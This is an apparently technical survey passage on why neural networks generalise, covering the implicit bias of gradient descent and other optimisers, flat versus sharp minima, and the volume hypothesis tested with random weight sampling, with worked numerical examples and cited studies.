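The optimiser affects which solution training finds, so Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to it when the predictions change. But they proved that in networks with normalisation layers, the weights can be made enormously larger without changing any prediction, and measures based on raw weight size then grow as well. The bound that did best in their tests depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It ranked the three collections correctly, but they computed it with an infinite-width approximation that leaves out both the optimiser and feature learning.

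### When each example comes once

SuperVision went through its training images about 90 times. But language models typically go through their training text at most once, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues note. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight.

When a model trains in a single pass over its data, every batch is new to it. The loss on each batch, measured before the weights change, is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on new data. The gradient is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new data, so SGD is in effect descending the test loss. Memorising an example can't lower this running loss unless the same text, or something like it, comes up again. This explains why training and test error stay close in a single pass. The explanation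 doesn't cover image networks trained over many passes, fine-tuning on small data sets, or text with many duplicates, some of which language models can recite word for word.

Single-pass training doesn't explain why the loss on new text becomes so low. A lookup table that stores each passage with the word that followed it also has no gap between training and test loss in a single pass, because it fails equally on every passage it hasn't seen. A trained transformer predicts well on passages that have never occurred before, so gradient descent must have found regularities that old and new text share.

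## Which of the many fitting solutions does gradient descent prefer?

When a network has more weights than it needs, infinitely many settings usually fit the training examples, so something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches. Implicit regularisation is the idea that the training procedure favours simple solutions. The strongest version of this idea is that gradient descent always ends at the fitting solution with the smallest value of some complexity measure R(w), and that solutions with small R predict well. Theorists have proved this for linear regression, but it fails for some networks that are only slightly more complicated.

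### The smallest solution in linear regression

Take the linear model f(x) = w·x with more weights than examples, and the loss ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is Σrᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is the error on example i. Every step therefore adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to w. If training starts at w = 0, the final weights must have the form

w = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

Any other exact fit can be written as w + v, where v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, because otherwise the predictions would change. But w is a sum of those inputs, so v·w is also 0, and

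‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

Every other solution is therefore longer than the one that gradient descent finds.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with the target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. All the updates point along (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero stops at w = (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. The weights (5, 0) also fit, but their squared length is 25. The two solutions make different predictions for the new input (1, 0), where the first gives 1 and the second gives 5.

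*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that if training starts elsewhere, it ends at the solution closest to the starting point. For example, training that starts at (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4).

### The widest margin in classification

Classification usually uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x)) for weights w, an input x and a label y of +1 or −1, or its extension to many classes, cross-entropy. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, no finite weights minimise this loss, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of w forever, but the predicted labels depend only on its direction.

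Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps, with a small enough learning rate,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with y·ŵ·x ≥ 1 on every example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The starting point doesn't affect the final direction.

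The examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction of the weights, because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially with an example's distance from the boundary. If one example has a score y·w·x of 10 and another has a score of 20, the first affects the weights about 22,000 times as strongly. Once the weights have doubled in length, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million.

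The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that taking larger steps to compensate for the vanishing gradients improves the rate to ln t/√t for the exponential loss. They also showed that losses whose tails shrink too slowly don't lead to the maximum margin.

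This slow improvement may explain why further training can be useful after a model classifies every training example correctly. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts such a rise because, as the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about every image, including the ones it gets wrong. The theorem doesn't cover this network, so the agreement is only suggestive.

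### The starting point matters

In a network with several layers, the solution can also depend on the initial weights. The two-weight network from the first section has the loss ½(ab − 1)². With infinitesimal steps, a changes at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2(ab − 1)ab + 2(ab − 1)ab = 0

The difference a² − b² never changes, so the starting weights determine which point on the curve ab = 1 training reaches. Weights that start at (0.1, 0) end near (1.002, 0.998), and weights that start at (3, 0) end near (3.02, 0.33). Vardi describes the general law that, in fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, the sum of the squared weights in one layer minus the sum in the next stays constant.

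Both end points of the two-weight network compute f(x) = x, so the choice has no effect on predictions. With two inputs it can have a large effect. Woodworth and colleagues studied a network in 2020 that computes a linear function whose weight on input i is pᵢ² − qᵢ², with every pᵢ and qᵢ starting at the same value α. For the single example used above, x = (1, 2) with target 5, solving the training equations gives these final weights:

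| Starting value, α | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

Large initial weights put the network in the kernel regime, where gradient descent gives the same solution as ordinary linear regression. Tiny initial weights lead to a sparse solution, which relies almost entirely on one input, because gradient descent then minimises |w₁| + |w₂| instead of w₁² + w₂². Weights that are already large grow faster in this network, so the weight on the input with the stronger signal outgrows the other. If the correct output depends on only one input, tiny initial weights lead to nearly the right function, but if it depends on both, large initial weights may do better.

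### Low rank, and the failure of norms

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings viewers would give to films they haven't seen. It is possible only if the table has some structure, and the usual assumption is that it has low rank. In a table of rank 1, every entry is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. A table of rank r is a sum of r such tables.

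If we write the table as a product of two matrices and fit the known entries by gradient descent, we are training a two-layer linear network. When the weights start small, training tends to find a low-rank table even if the matrices are large enough to produce any rank. To see why, suppose a simplified case has two separate directions with target strengths 2 and 1, each with its own pair of weights starting at 0.001. The weights grow at a rate proportional to the strength of their target, so when the product in the stronger direction has reached 1, the product in the weaker one is still only about 0.001. The network is therefore close to rank 1 for a while, and if one direction is enough to fit the known entries, little error remains to make another one grow.

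In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that such training minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions). *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cast doubt on this and suggested that no simple norm would work. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that none does, using a table with two rows and two columns:

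[?, 1; 1, 0]

Every norm of the table becomes large when the missing entry, z, does, and the common norms, including the nuclear norm, are smallest at z = 0. The determinant of a completed table is z·0 − 1·1 = −1 for any z, but Razin and Cohen showed that the determinant keeps its sign throughout training with infinitesimal steps. About half of random starts have a positive determinant, so in those runs the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, z has to grow without limit. For example, when the off-diagonal entries are near 1 and the bottom-right entry is 0.01, z must be about 100 or more.

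Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity as the fit improves, while the table approaches rank 1. With z = 100, the singular values of the fitted table are about 100 and 0.01. If the bottom-right entry differs slightly from zero, z stays finite, but it can still be far from the value that minimises any given norm.

Rank describes this behaviour better than a norm does. Vardi cites later evidence that matrix factorisation with very small initial weights behaves like a step-by-step search that raises the rank only when necessary. Razin and Cohen found a similar preference for low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a kind of nonlinear convolutional network. They hypothesised that some notion of rank might also explain generalisation in practical networks.

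### How far the proofs reach

For classification, the maximum-margin theorem extends to fully connected linear networks of any depth. A weaker version holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks qualify if they have no residual connections and no bias terms (learned constants added to a unit's sum) after the first hidden layer. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once the loss of such a network is small enough, training with infinitesimal steps drives the direction of its weights towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

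Vardi notes that such a point need not be even a local maximum, just as a point with zero slope need not be a minimum. The margin here is also measured relative to the size of all the network's weights, not as a distance between photographs. Theorists need generalisation bounds to turn a large margin of this kind into a prediction guarantee, and it is unclear whether the known bounds are tight enough to be useful.

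For regression with squared error, the strong claim fails even for a single ReLU, because gradient descent from zero does not always minimise any one formula R(w), other than a constant, among the fitting solutions. Gradient descent does find a solution whose weight length is within a factor of two of the smallest possible. The low-rank preference doesn't carry over in general either, since two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small data sets show no bias towards low-rank weight matrices.

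In 2022, Vardi's survey described the implicit bias of networks with residual connections as poorly understood. These connections are standard in transformers, so the claim that gradient descent picks simple transformers remains a conjecture. The theorems also describe the end of very long training on a fixed set of examples, but a language model trained on most of its text only once stops training long before it could fit every token.

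### Adam and Muon

Plain gradient descent favors short weight vectors, but not every optimizer does. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum didn't change the final direction of the weight vector in their linear example, but Adam converged to a different boundary.

How an optimiser measures the size of a step helps explain which solution it prefers. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. A method that uses only the signs of the gradients takes the step that lowers the loss fastest when the largest change in any one weight is fixed, and Adam behaves similarly when its gradients change slowly. For a single positive example at x = (1, 2), gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), while a sign-based method moves them along (1, 1). These are also the maximum-margin directions for the two measures of size.

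*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to networks. It proves that Adam, without the small constant usually added for numerical stability, is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are about equal. It is biased towards a large margin relative to the weight matrices' largest singular values. Both results are for homogeneous networks with smooth nonlinear functions and a decaying learning rate, and they guarantee only the same first-order conditions as before. They still imply that the bias of gradient descent depends on which version of it is used, and that the minimum-norm explanation doesn't directly describe the optimisers people use for language models.

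### Finite steps and random batches

Infinitesimal steps leave out two features of real training that might also affect the choice of solution. In 2020, Barrett and Dherin calculated that gradient descent with a small but finite learning rate η closely follows the path that infinitesimal steps would take on a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

The extra term steers training away from steep regions. In the two-weight network it equals (η/2)(a² + b²)L, so it favours weights that are close in size. The term is zero wherever the loss is zero, so it can affect which solution training reaches but can't move the weights once they fit the data perfectly.

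Smith and colleagues derived a similar formula for random batches. It replaces ‖∇L‖² with the squared gradient of each batch's loss, averaged over the batches. Suppose two batches have slopes of +3 and −3 for the same weight. The full gradient is zero, so the first formula gives no penalty, but the average squared slope is 9, so the second formula does. SGD is therefore biased toward weights where the batches' gradients agree.

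Noise in the labels has a more lasting effect because the errors never go to zero. In the two-weight network, each finite step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, so the difference keeps shrinking. If we add fresh noise with variance 1 to the target at every step and use η = 0.1, the difference shrinks by about 1% or more per step on average and falls to 1% of its initial value within about 460 steps. The weights end up fluctuating around (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the flattest minima, wherever they started. According to Vardi, label noise produces sparse solutions in networks of Woodworth's type even when the initial weights are large.

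### Matching SGD without the noise

Many researchers believed that random batches were essential to good predictions. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. They began with the settings of a well-tuned SGD run and changed them in stages. Each full-batch row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

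| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| A limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The batch-gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

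The penalty was the extra term from the SGD formula, computed on fixed blocks of images. Adding it to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already includes its effect. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient instead of the penalty did not work as well, giving 61% or 79% depending on the kind of noise.

These runs still used random shifts and reflections of the images. To remove all randomness, the team made ten altered copies of each image before training and never changed them. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set.

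Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least on CIFAR-10. Longer training and the gradient limit closed 18 points of the original 20-point gap, so most of it came from poor optimisation. The last two points came mainly from a bias that SGD produces automatically. Noise is still useful in ordinary training because it helps produce this bias with much less computation. Without it, Geiping and colleagues needed ten times as many passes through the data.

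### The case for flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Researchers have long suspected that flat minima predict better on new data. One argument is that the test loss surface is shifted slightly from the training loss surface, and a small shift raises the test loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added an argument based on description length. Weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits of precision, so they take less information to store.

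Gradient descent tends to end in flatter places because it can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts attribute this to rotations of the sharpest directions during unstable periods of training, in 2026 work described in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse predictions than small ones.

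Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, seeks flat minima deliberately. It first takes a step of length ρ uphill, to approximately the worst nearby point, then uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves accuracy, and vision transformers seem to benefit in particular, but flatness isn't necessarily the reason for these gains.

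### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight network, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is about 50 times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), although both make the same predictions. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks have the same problem. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can scale up one layer's weights and scale down the next layer's without changing any prediction. Under mild conditions, this rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as we like.

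Measuring the size of the low-loss region around a minimum doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. In the two-weight network, the region where ab is within 0.01 of 1 has an area of about 0.046 between a = 1 and a = 10. The region narrows as a grows, but each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved the equivalent result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, so all minima of those networks are equally flat by this measure.

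Defenders of flatness can reply that training doesn't apply such rescalings, so sharpness might still distinguish the solutions that training finds. They can also change the definition. Adaptive sharpness measures how much the loss rises when each weight moves in proportion to its size. If we change a by a small fraction ε₁ and b by ε₂, the loss of the two-weight network rises by about ½(ε₁ + ε₂)² at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two points count as equally sharp. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that other kinds of rescaling can still change many of the measures in use.

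### Testing whether flatness predicts accuracy

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in several large groups of trained networks (*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, 2023). If networks at flatter minima predict better, the sharper networks in each group should have higher test errors.

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on the exact measure.
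- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, sharpness didn't identify the best ones on ImageNet. On drawings and other unusual images, the sharper versions consistently did better.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although errors on one of the tests ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Flatter ResNets did better than sharper ones trained with the same augmentations, but this pattern didn't hold between ResNets trained with different augmentations, and it wasn't consistent among the transformers.

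The team's explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. High learning rates lead to flatter solutions and often help when a network trains from scratch. In fine-tuning, they can do harm by overwriting useful features the model has already learned. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on unusual images, but that measuring sharpness layer by layer was more informative for models partway between the original and fine-tuned weights.

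A weaker claim is that the flattest solutions predict well, even if some sharp ones do too. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this on a simple task. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and found that the claim held for some but not all of four similar networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

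| Network | Do all the flattest solutions predict well? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term lets a hidden unit switch on for one training example and no others. A network made of such units memorises the training set and is wrong on every new input, yet no solution that fits the training set is flatter. In the table's last row, memorising solutions are also among the flattest, but SAM did not converge to them, so something besides flatness must have determined which solution it reached.

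### Neural shattering

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied how much the 2/η limit guarantees by itself. They considered all two-layer ReLU networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η, with inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. The gap between training and test error does go to zero for these networks as the number of examples n grows. But the worst-case gap can shrink no faster than about

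n^(−2/(d+1))

At this rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples when d = 10, and more than 10^15 times as many when d = 100. For solutions that weight decay keeps small, the gap shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/4), so 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it in any dimension.

The proof relies on sharpness being defined by the curvature of the training loss, which is an average over all the examples. A unit that is active on very few examples adds little to that curvature, even if its weights are large. In Liang and colleagues' bound, a unit whose boundary lies a distance t from the centre of the ball counts in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2). With d = 10, a unit whose boundary is halfway to the surface counts about 1/4,000 as much as one whose boundary passes through the centre.

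A high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many separate caps near its surface. The construction places one unit on each cap, which produces a huge family of functions that are flat by the 2/η standard but differ where there are hardly any training examples. No method can tell these functions apart without an enormous amount of data. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the units break the data set into small pieces.

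Training can produce such networks. The team trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a low learning rate, the units stayed active on much more of the data, and the error was 0.055. The theorem assumes evenly spread inputs, which photographs are not, so it doesn't imply that flat image networks predict badly. But it rules out flatness alone as a general explanation of why networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

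In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found that the stability limit also affects which examples a network learns first. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks until the sharpness reached 2/η, then either kept the learning rate the same or halved it to let the sharpness rise again. Staying at the limit sped up learning on mislabelled images and artificially exaggerated ones, but slowed it on typical images and those near the class boundary. The exaggerated images lost this advantage when the team shifted each one in a random direction instead of a shared one. In a smaller experiment, the network fitted such a group with rarely active units that had large weights, as in neural shattering.

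## Is it the optimiser or the architecture that selects?

According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the weight space than those that do not. If this is right, almost any method of fitting the data should produce a network that generalises well, and networks predict well mainly because of their architecture. Theories of implicit regularisation, by contrast, assume that gradient descent has to pick a good solution out of many bad ones.

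*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) gave an early hint, reporting that a convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model under all 13 training methods tried. But those methods all searched for a low loss step by step, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without any search.

### Random weights favour simple functions

Many weight settings compute the same function. If some functions correspond to far more settings than others, random weights will usually produce those functions.

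A single threshold unit shows this on a small scale. Give it two inputs, each +1 or −1, and let it output "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b evenly between −1 and 1, the 16 possible functions have these probabilities:

| Type of function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or depends on one input only | 6 | 1/12 |
| Singles out one of the four input pairs | 8 | 1/16 |
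| Tests whether the two inputs are equal | 2 | 0 |

The simplest functions are the most likely because one of the three terms is often larger than the other two combined and then determines the output alone.

The effect is very large in larger networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that the probability P(f) of drawing a function f falls exponentially with its complexity K(f), which is roughly the length of its shortest description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied this simplicity bias in networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so it could compute any of 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. To estimate K, the team wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string and measured how well the string compressed.

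The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. In a network with ordinary random weights, the probability P(f) of computing a particular function f falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth. The network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the bias were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

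Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by using an S-shaped activation function and making the initial weights eight times larger. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more likely. The team then trained the original and modified networks with SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs, which left 2^64 functions that fitted the data. On simple targets, the modified network made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. A learner that picked a fitting function at random did no better than chance on any target.

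In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error. It hardly affected the network with the strong bias, because that network rarely produces complex functions even when they are allowed.

The team could also predict how often SGD would find functions of each complexity, using only the probabilities under random weights and each function's chance of fitting the data. This supports the view that SGD behaves much like random sampling among fitting solutions. But the experiment did not vary simplicity bias alone, because larger initial weights also change how signals and gradients pass through a network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger weights again went with worse predictions, but those networks were too big for the full calculation.

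Simplicity bias helps only when the target is simple. Every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible targets. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all. They accept that SGD may explain much of the difference between good networks and better ones, for instance through feature learning.

### Guess and Check

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is a procedure called Guess and Check, which finds weights without using gradients. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and draws again if it doesn't.

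Suppose each draw has probability p of computing the correct function. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain why Guess and Check then behaves like a choice among only about 1/p hypotheses, however many the network could represent. The draws don't depend on the training data, so we can imagine listing them in advance. The chance that the correct function is missing from the first N draws is (1 − p)^N, which is at most δ if

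N = ln(1/δ)/p

The correct function fits every example, so the procedure stops when it reaches that function, if not before. Its answer is therefore one of the first N functions on the list. A function with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the N functions is this bad and still fits is at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

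ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n

which is close to ln(1/p)/n when p is tiny. For p = 2^(−100), δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the error rate is below 0.8% with a probability of at least 98%.

The number of weights does not appear in this bound. The bound depends on how likely random weights are to compute the target, and simplicity bias makes this far more likely for simple targets. The argument assumes correct labels and a target that the network can compute exactly. It also doesn't give the value of p for any practical task.

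### Guessing with up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the current form of the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, after trying Guess and Check on real images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, yet the guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD.

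That last comparison held only between networks with similar losses. Larger weights alone can lower the loss, so the team rescaled each layer to a standard size before measuring the loss. Chiang acknowledges in slides on the work that SGD does much better when all the networks that fit the data are compared, regardless of loss, because most guessed networks have a high loss. If SGD reliably reaches low-loss solutions that guessing rarely finds, it does some of the selecting.

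The team also tried larger training sets with two search methods that use no gradients, one of which changes a single weight at a time, and accuracy was again similar to SGD's. Because both methods still improve the network gradually, these results show that gradients may be unnecessary, but not that a typical network that fits the training data will generalise well.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found two problems with the original comparison, one of which was the initial weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With the smaller weights of a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes,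 and SGD stops while the class boundary is still close to some of the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because it checks only the predicted classes.

The other problem was how Chiang and colleagues standardised the loss. They divided the output by the product of the layers' weight sizes, a quantity that can grow with width even when the function stays the same. On this measure, wider guessed networks looked better than narrow ones with the same loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest change in output they found across the images, the wider networks looked worse.

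Peleg and Hein therefore relied on plain test accuracy, averaged over all the networks that fitted the data. Extra width improved SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check, or to the share of guesses that fitted the data, so the benefit of width must come from SGD. Extra depth made guessed networks worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every image, and it improved nearly all of them. With so few examples, the volume hypothesis looks wrong, because good solutions exist but are a small minority.

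### Estimating volumes with more data

Results on 32 images are weak evidence about ordinary training, but Guess and Check can't handle training sets much larger than that. If each guess had an even chance of getting each of 32 labels right, it would take about 4 billion guesses on average to fit them all. For 600 images in ten classes, with a one-in-ten chance on each label, it would take about 10^600.

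The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001, estimates such tiny volumes without relying on random guesses to land in them. It walks randomly through the weight space and keeps a score for each combination of training and test accuracy. Every visit to a combination raises its score and makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the scores show the volume of each.

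Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a variant of this method on four tasks. They found that typical low-loss networks generally predicted at least as well as those trained by SGD. They call this a high-entropy advantage, because entropy is the logarithm of volume. But the advantage faded in one task when the network was 1,000 units wide, and they report in the version published in 2026 that it is more pronounced in narrower networks. The network in the MNIST test was much narrower than practical networks. It had only 362 weights and was trained on 250 images, so it had little capacity to overfit.

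The same group later studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in grokking, and suggests that gradient-based methods lower the loss so quickly that they get stuck in bad solutions. If so, the optimiser's bias would be harmful in these cases.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm on convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. The table shows test accuracy for their base network. The "random" columns give the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, which is the accuracy Guess and Check would probably find. Fashion-MNIST is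 a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. On MNIST, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent fell from 30 points to 13.5. With full-batch gradient descent, the gap narrowed in all six combinations of network and data set as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, and in five of the six as it rose from 300 to 600. With SGD on small batches, the gap widened slightly in three of the six over the second interval.

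Error rates support the volume hypothesis less strongly. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. With more images, this ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in percentage points therefore narrowed partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. The networks also had binary weights, which required a special version of gradient descent, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

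Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as a more basic idea than the claim that good solutions fill most of the volume. Whether a solution that fits the training set generalises also depends on the target, so that claim almost restates what needs explaining. Simplicity bias is a property of the network and can be measured without any target.

### What theorists have proved about random solutions

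In 2025, Alexander and colleagues analysed Guess and Check in matrix factorisation, the table-filling task from the previous section. They proved that it becomes no better than ignoring the data as width grows, but approaches perfect recovery as depth grows.

A two-by-two table shows the reason. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3, ?. If the table has rank 1, the missing entry must be 6. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent contributions, and the four entries are almost independent of each other. Fitting the three known entries therefore gives almost no information about the fourth, and guesses for it scatter around zero. In a product of many narrow random matrices, each multiplication tends to stretch one direction more than the others, so the product is close to rank 1 and the missing entry must be near 6.

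The width result is the first proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent, whose bias towards low-rank solutions doesn't depend on a narrow network. The depth result needs a target of rank 1, because products of many random matrices are close to rank 1. This may be why depth helped here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, where the target was a class of images and extra layers made random networks less likely to fit it. Alexander and colleagues also cover some nonlinear versions of matrix factorisation, but not ordinary image networks.

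Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more encouraging result for deep ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with its weights drawn evenly from a bounded range among all those that fit n examples to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target almost exactly, then, apart from constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong by more than the tolerance is at most

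wdWD/n

The learner doesn't need to know the size of the smaller network, and the bound holds for the smallest one that works.

The proof places a copy of the small network inside the large one and uses strongly negative biases to keep all the other units at zero. The weights applied to those units' outputs can then take any value, because they always multiply zero. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one 1,000, each layer between hidden units has a million weights, and 990,000 of them are free. Only the remaining 10,000 or so, along with the biases, have to lie in narrow ranges. One small solution therefore corresponds to a huge volume of the large network's parameter space, which makes p large enough for the 1/p argument to work.

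With d = 3 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Learning therefore needs far fewer examples than counting weights would suggest. But the bound still grows with W and D, so although it explains why extra size does limited harm, it doesn't explain why extra size often helps.

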